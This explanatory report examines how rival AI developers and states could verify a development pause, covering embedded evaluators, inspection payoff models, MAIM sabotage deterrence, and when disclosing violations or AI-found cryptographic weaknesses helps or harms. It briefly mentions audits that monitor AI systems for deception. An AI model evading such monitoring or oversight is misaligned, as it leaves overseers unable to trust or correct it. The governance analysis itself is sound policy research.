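### Evaluators who stay

Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as Amodei promised in September 2026, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An evaluator who can see the company's plans and unreleased models and talk to its staff may notice things that a chip or power meter would not record.

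The American inspectors stationed at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk had far less access than METR had when it measured research speed at Anthropic, but they were better placed to reassure a rival. They worked for the United States, under a treaty that gave the Soviet Union the same right to station inspectors in Utah. They also had a narrow question to answer, which was whether anything leaving the factory could be an SS-20. METR's question was much broader, and it published its answer only after Anthropic had removed confidential evidence. OpenAI can believe METR's conclusion if it trusts METR, but a Chinese ministry has less reason to trust it.

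Rivals could combine the two approaches. Evaluators approved by both sides would get wide access but publish only short answers to fixed questions, such as whether any training run had exceeded the agreed limit that week. The company and the evaluators would both sign each answer, like the team chiefs at a missile base. A company would still have to trust the evaluators not to pass on its secrets, which would be much harder with evaluators from a foreign government than with METR. American companies could get some practice by working with the auditors they have promised to hire under the White House Accord, but no Chinese developer has signed the accord.

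The strictest kind of audit isn't available yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an audit scale by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose top level combines surprise visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception. They judged that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Can inspectors do without the missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, but they were still hopeful because access can often substitute for technology. If chips can't report their own location, governments can send people to count them. If governments can't classify a program from its power use, they can let inspectors read the code. They could therefore start an agreement soon if they were willing to give up a lot of secrecy, or wait for tools that would let them give up less.

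Delaying inspections of AI computing is risky because the amount of computing needed for a given AI capability shrinks each year, which will leave inspectors with more places to search. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, compares computing to uranium because a global network of inspectors already tracks nuclear material. However, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink each year.

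Other gaps have little to do with hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or what would happen after someone found a violation. Baker and colleagues caution that a rule may be easy to verify and still fail to prevent the danger. Two rivals could have common knowledge that both were staying under a limit on computing power, and then find that a dangerous model needed less than the limit allowed.

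### What better detection is worth

Imperfect inspections can make a pause possible. In Alder and Birch's earlier game, racing alone had a payoff of 5, and detection reduced the racer's payoff by 3. If inspectors detect a lone racer with probability *d*, each company needs to be at least 2/(1 + 3*d*) confident that the other will pause. The required confidence is 91 percent at *d* = 0.4 and 65 percent at *d* = 0.7.

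A modest increase in checking could achieve this. Suppose a secret training run would force Birch to falsify one in ten of its records. Inspectors who rerun five records chosen at random have a 41 percent chance of picking at least one false record. With twelve, they have a 72 percent chance.

Now suppose each company thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other's board will race no matter what, so neither can be more than 75 percent confident that the other will pause. When *d* is 0.4, that isn't enough confidence for either to pause, so both race, but they can pause together when *d* is 0.7.

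The improvement helps only if both companies know about it and can count on each other to know. If the inspectors start checking twelve records instead of five without telling anyone, Birch still thinks *d* is about 0.4 and still races. The inspectors will probably catch Birch, but the pause will have failed. The new rate, like the quality of any inspection, has to be common belief or close to it.

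Rivals could run a trial to measure how often inspectors find false records, much as the United States and the Soviet Union compared their instruments on two nuclear explosions in 1988. Each side would plant some false records at a test site and let the other side's inspectors look for them. Both could then publish how many the inspectors found, but not how they found them. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programs and for teams that try to defeat the proposed checks before anyone relies on them.

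The trial should count false alarms too. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse a pausing company with probability *f*, whatever its rival is doing, and the accusation costs it 3. Pausing is then worth 3*f* less, and the required confidence becomes

(2 + 3*f*)/(1 + 3*d*)

With *d* at 0.7 and *f* at 0.1, this is 74 percent, so Alder and Birch can only just pause. If *f* is 0.2, it rises to 84 percent and the pause fails. A stricter test that catches more cheats can therefore make a pause less likely if it also accuses too many honest companies.

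### Watching and threatening sabotage

Some strategists think that rival states could restrain each other without admitting inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state watches its rivals' most advanced AI projects. If a state seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centers. The expectation of sabotage leaves states with little reason to seek such power.

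In the payoff table, the threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive, as a penalty does. Its great advantage is that it doesn't require the rival's consent. But it depends on secret surveillance, which makes it hard to establish common belief about the chance of detection. To deter a rival, a state has to convince it that the surveillance works well. The most convincing proof would be to reveal something the surveillance had found, but that might show the rival which leak to close.

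AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states could see well enough at all, for four reasons:

1. Chips and data centers are only rough signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had allowed the company to build it cheaply.
2. A breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to notice and respond.
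3. Each country has many laboratories, often spread over several sites.
4. The spying is itself provocative, because an agent who can watch a rival's research can also steal it.

A state could therefore miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. In an example with invented but not extreme numbers, one in ten of the projects a state watches is a real bid for dominance. Warning signs appear in 80 percent of the real bids and 20 percent of the harmless projects. A project that shows the signs has only a 31 percent chance of being a real bid, so if the state attacked every time it saw them, about two attacks in three would hit a harmless project. If it waited for stronger signs, which appear in 40 percent of the real bids and 2 percent of the harmless projects, most of its attacks would hit real bids, but it would miss 60 percent of the real bids.

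Fear of sabotage could also start the conflict it is meant to prevent. AI Frontiers describes a state that decides to attack first because it expects its rival to attack on mere suspicion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think carefully designed deterrence might be an alternative to racing, and they also list preventive war among the dangers of a race.

States would also need to know what they were forbidden to do. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts the common assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

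MAIM's proponents answer that the threat exists whether or not anyone recommends it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the original argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and presents stabilizing measures as the way to manage the impulse to intervene. This is a reasonable reply to people who find MAIM too dangerous to discuss, but it doesn't help a state tell a real bid for dominance from a harmless project.

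Agreed inspections might help states tell destabilizing AI projects from acceptable ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states should be able to make this distinction so that they don't destroy data centers that merely serve customers. A government that fears such an attack has a selfish reason to let inspectors in, even if it doesn't care about a pause, because an inspector's signed report that a data center is serving customers may be its best protection against a nervous rival.

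## When making something public does harm

An inspector's signed report may reassure a nervous rival, but inspectors will sometimes find that a company is cheating. If they announce it, the cheating becomes common knowledge, and other companies may abandon a pause they would otherwise have kept. Publicity can also speed up a race or lead everyone into the same mistake.

### Violations that others copy

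Suppose Alder has joined a pause with five other developers, and inspectors announce that the smallest of them has trained a prohibited model. That company is too far behind to threaten anyone, but Alder now wonders about the other four. Before the announcement, Alder saw a 90 percent chance that the pause was healthy, with each member 2 percent likely to cheat, and a 10 percent chance that it was hollow, with each member 30 percent likely to cheat. The announcement cuts its confidence in a healthy pause to 38 percent. Its confidence that all four are complying falls from 85 to 50 percent, below the two-thirds it needs to keep pausing, so Alder goes back to racing.

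Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, call this the pessimism mechanism. They add a threat mechanism, in which a state breaks the rules to defend itself against a particular violator. In their model, an enforcer who discovers a violation should hide it only if exposure wouldn't stop the violator and would lead others to follow its example. Otherwise, exposure either ends the violation or does little harm.

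They compared this prediction with 13 secret nuclear weapons programs, using declassified American documents where they could. The United States hid what it knew about five of them: Israel's, India's, Pakistan's, South Africa's and, before 1990, Iraq's. In all five cases, American officials thought the country wouldn't give up its program and that other countries might respond by seeking nuclear weapons of their own.

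By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel already had a nuclear weapon. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that other countries would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret. The United States didn't hide Brazil's program, though Brazil seemed as unlikely as Israel to give in to pressure. The only neighbor likely to react was Argentina, which had been discussing nuclear energy with Brazil since 1967.

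The documents are good evidence of what American officials feared, but not of what publicity would have done. The New York Times reported in 1970 that the U.S. government assumed Israel had the bomb, and no Arab state has built one since. The lack of official confirmation may have been enough to prevent a reaction, or officials may have exaggerated the danger. Carnegie and Carson also count Washington's private disclosures to other governments as publicity, so their cases don't separate the effects of common knowledge from those of just informing a rival.

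Exposure can also strengthen rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much larger than they had known, and governments gave them greater powers. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 led supplier countries to tighten their export rules, but it also led Pakistan to push ahead with its own bomb.

A policy of hiding violations has another drawback, which Carnegie and Carson acknowledge. Once states know that an enforcer sometimes keeps quiet about violations, they are less reassured when it reports none. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Birch is cheating, and inspectors would catch a cheat 70 percent of the time. The table shows how confident Alder can be that Birch is not cheating when the inspectors announce nothing.

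| Share of discovered violations that inspectors announce | Alder's confidence after hearing nothing |
|---|---|
| All | 83% |
| Half | 70% |
| A quarter | 65% |
| None | 60% |

Alder needs 67 percent, so inspectors who hide three out of four violations would ruin the pause even when Birch is honest. Inspectors may save an agreement by hiding one violation, but they can destroy it if they are known to hide violations regularly.

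### Breaches that demand a response

From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over Korea in jets with Chinese or North Korean markings. Americans at listening posts heard them speaking Russian. Neither government said anything in public. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, later explained that the American public would have expected a response, which might have widened the war. Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) treats such episodes as tacit cooperation, in which enemies help hide each other's actions to keep a war limited.

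Moscow and Washington probably came close to common knowledge between themselves, since each could guess that the other knew, but they kept it from their publics and allies. In private life, people often avoid common knowledge even between two people. Steven Pinker argues in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) that this is why they hint. A colleague can turn down a late-night invitation to come up for coffee without ending the friendship. Both may know what the invitation meant, but neither can be certain that the other knows they know. After a blunt proposition, they couldn't go on as if nothing had been said.

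A pause could face the same pressure. Suppose Birch runs a small prohibited experiment and stops when inspectors challenge it. The pause is now worth 3.8 to Alder instead of 4, still far better than the 2 it would get from a joint race. If Alder learns of the breach privately, it can protest and keep to the pause, but if the breach becomes public, investors and politicians may accuse Alder's managers of weakness. If that criticism reduces the value of the pause to Alder by more than 1.8, Alder will resume the race, leaving both companies worse off.

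However, publicity puts pressure on leaders but still leaves them a choice. Eisenhower kept to the 1958 test moratorium even after the Soviet Union had broken it. Rivals can make such restraint easier by agreeing on graded responses in advance, so that a small breach leads to an extra inspection instead of ending the pause. They also need some breaches to be embarrassing, because a company that expects its breaches to be handled privately has less reason to keep its word, and a private commission has little power over a government that denies the facts.

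### Coordinating on a mistake

People who want to match one another rely heavily on information that they all share, even if it is poor. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, examine when this does harm. Applied to AI, their model might describe developers who each set a pace of development. Each wants its pace to suit the real danger, but also wants to stay close to the others. Each has a private estimate of the danger and reads the same public report. Let β be the precision of the private estimates, α the precision of the report, and *r* the weight that a developer puts on matching the others. The share of attention that each developer gives to the public report is then

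α/(α + β(1 − *r*))

If nobody cared about matching (*r* = 0), this would be the statistically correct weight. As *r* rises, people give the report more weight than its accuracy justifies. The table uses *r* = 3/4 and scales the average squared error so that it equals 1 when there is no report.

| Precision of the report, compared with a private estimate | Weight on the report | Average squared error |
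|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 1 |
| One-eighth | 33% | 1.33 |
| One-half | 67% | 1 |
| Equal | 80% | 0.68 |
| Four times | 94% | 0.22 |

A poor report therefore leaves the developers further from the right pace than no report would. If they cared less about matching each other, they would mostly ignore the report.

Svensson (2005) replied that Morris and Shin's model favors openness. Making an existing public report more precise can do harm only if the report is less than one-eighth as precise as people's private estimates, which should be rare. It should be especially rare for information about rivals, because a company's private information about them is usually poor. Morris and Shin find that a more precise public report always helps when people have no useful private information.

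The result also depends on how welfare is measured. Morris and Shin count only how close players' actions are to the truth, because in their model one player's gain from matching the others is cancelled by other players' losses. A pause is different because most of its value comes from everyone stopping together. The economist Hellwig studied companies setting prices, where everyone benefits from more similar prices, and found that public announcements always improved welfare.

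A false public report that rivals are racing can lead them to race, even if none of them believes it at first. Suppose Alder is 80 percent sure that Birch will pause. A newspaper then claims that both companies are secretly training larger models. Alder knows the claim is false about itself and doesn't believe it about Birch. But Alder thinks there is a one in five chance that Birch will believe the claim about Alder and race in response. Alder's confidence in Birch falls to 64 percent, which is too low for Alder to pause, so it races. Birch may reason the same way, in which case the report comes true and seems to have been accurate all along.

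In the late 1950s, American politicians and newspapers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Photographs from spy planes gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt it, but he didn't want to reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellites disproved it the next year, but the United States still went on to build about a thousand long-range missiles, partly because of the supposed gap. Publishing more of the secret evidence against it would probably have helped.

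### Learning that the race is close

Developers may also react badly to accurate news about one another. In the first formal model of an AI race, developers who knew more about their rivals' progress could take greater risks. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) examine how far this result depends on the model's assumptions.

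In their version, two developers start with different capabilities and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A developer's performance is its capability minus its safety, and better performance makes it more likely to win. A disaster follows with probability 1 minus the winner's safety. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a developer and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth something in between, and is worth less when the developers are more hostile.

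The effect of information is easiest to see when the better performer always wins. The figures below come from the draft's formulas for that case, assuming that losing is worth 0.1.

| Capabilities of the two developers | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.86 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 50% | 0 |

When two developers discover that they are nearly level, they cut almost all their safety work to get ahead. If they discover that one is far ahead, the leader can be careful and still stay ahead.

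Which effect matters more depends on how decisive a small lead is. Emery and colleagues measure this with a number, *m*. A developer ahead by 0.5 in performance wins 73 percent of the time when *m* is 2 and 95 percent when *m* is 6. In their main example, knowing each other's capabilities makes disaster more likely only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, openness is safer. In the same draft, they also find that disaster becomes more likely if part of the danger comes from the loser's system, because each developer then relies on the other's caution.

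Emery and colleagues suggest that, in the race for the atomic bomb, the United States put development ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. But strong evidence by the end of 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb didn't slow the project much. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but hardly anyone else did.

Like the first model, this one leaves out agreements, because each developer chooses only once. When rivals have an agreement, hidden progress becomes the greater danger, as Fudenberg and Koh found. A figure that would speed up a race if published today might be what inspectors need under a pause. Another public measurement probably adds little pressure on the leading American companies, which already believe they are only a few months apart. Publishing details of how a company sped up its research could do more harm, since rivals could copy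 them.

### A warning without the method

Research on encryption tested in practice how much AI companies could reveal without helping attackers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks in detail. The company could publish them at little risk because neither affected any system in use, but later findings did affect such systems.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the American government's standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Both companies said they would move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods, the names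 of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The announcement gave defenders something to do without telling attackers how the weaknesses worked, but it still gave attackers a hint. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, had already advised people to assume that two of the most widely used kinds of encryption were affected.

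The official warnings three days earlier had been less clear. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, called the discoveries part of "a significant threat". In another, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts. The price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. Investors couldn't tell whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin, but each could expect others to sell.

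The companies' joint statement explains why they test their models' code-breaking abilities, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It doesn't mention a pause, so someone who read only the statement would probably think that the companies' AI-powered cryptography research was continuing. Yet *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this research at the NSA's request. One of them dated Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

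If the report is right, three rivals stopped the same line of work within a few weeks. It is unclear from the accounts whether each knew that the others had stopped. They may have stopped regardless, because an American company can't easily refuse a request from the NSA, whatever its rivals do, so the episode is weak evidence that they would stop because the others did. One of the sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

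Secrecy about the pause made sense at first. If three companies had announced in November that they were stopping cryptography research, every intelligence service would have guessed that there was something to find. Once the warnings of December 2 had revealed that, the companies could have confirmed the pause and its rough scope without disclosing any mathematics. They may have stayed silent because the government objected or because they still hoped to resume. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research itself. While the terms of the pause are secret, outsiders can't judge whether it only limited disclosure or also slowed research.

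Companies can also prove some things without revealing how they did them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to check because anyone can see whether it recovers secret keys. A company could let outsiders supply the test cases and return only the recovered keys. A claim that an attack only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is much harder to check. The December findings may be of this kind, since VandeHei reports that the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they might with enough computing power. The companies could at least publish a digital fingerprint of their written findings, so they could prove later that they hadn't changed the document.

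### Choosing whom to tell

A reasonable rule is to tell everyone who has to rely on a fact, tell them together, and leave out whatever they don't need in order to act.

| Who has to act on it | Whom to tell | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People nobody could list in advance | The public | The terms of a pause, the threshold that triggers it, advice to replace weak encryption |
| A known group whose members depend on one another | The whole group at once, so that each knows the others have heard | A failed safety test, a suspected breach, a notice about a data center |
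| One party | That party alone | A security hole in its data center |

Telling the members of a group one by one spreads the secret as widely as a meeting would, but without creating common knowledge.

The group needs a deadline for investigating suspected breaches in private. It can take, say, 30 days, and then publish its finding unless the violator has fixed the breach. It should publish sooner if the breach endangers people outside the group. The deadline has to be public, or people will no longer be reassured when the group publishes nothing.

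If a secret is likely to leak, publishing it first is usually better, because a leak reaches people at different times and in different versions. Publishing measurements of progress calls for more caution, because news that rivals are evenly matched may speed them up if they have no agreement yet. An auditor might therefore withhold the figures until the rivals agree to a pause and the figures are needed to check compliance. For American companies, sharing information through a government or an auditor may also carry less antitrust risk than sharing it directly.

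The method behind a dangerous discovery should stay with the few people who need it to build a defense, even after everyone knows the discovery exists. But once defenders have replaced the vulnerable systems, or a rival has found the same method, secrecy protects very little and keeps other researchers from checking the work.
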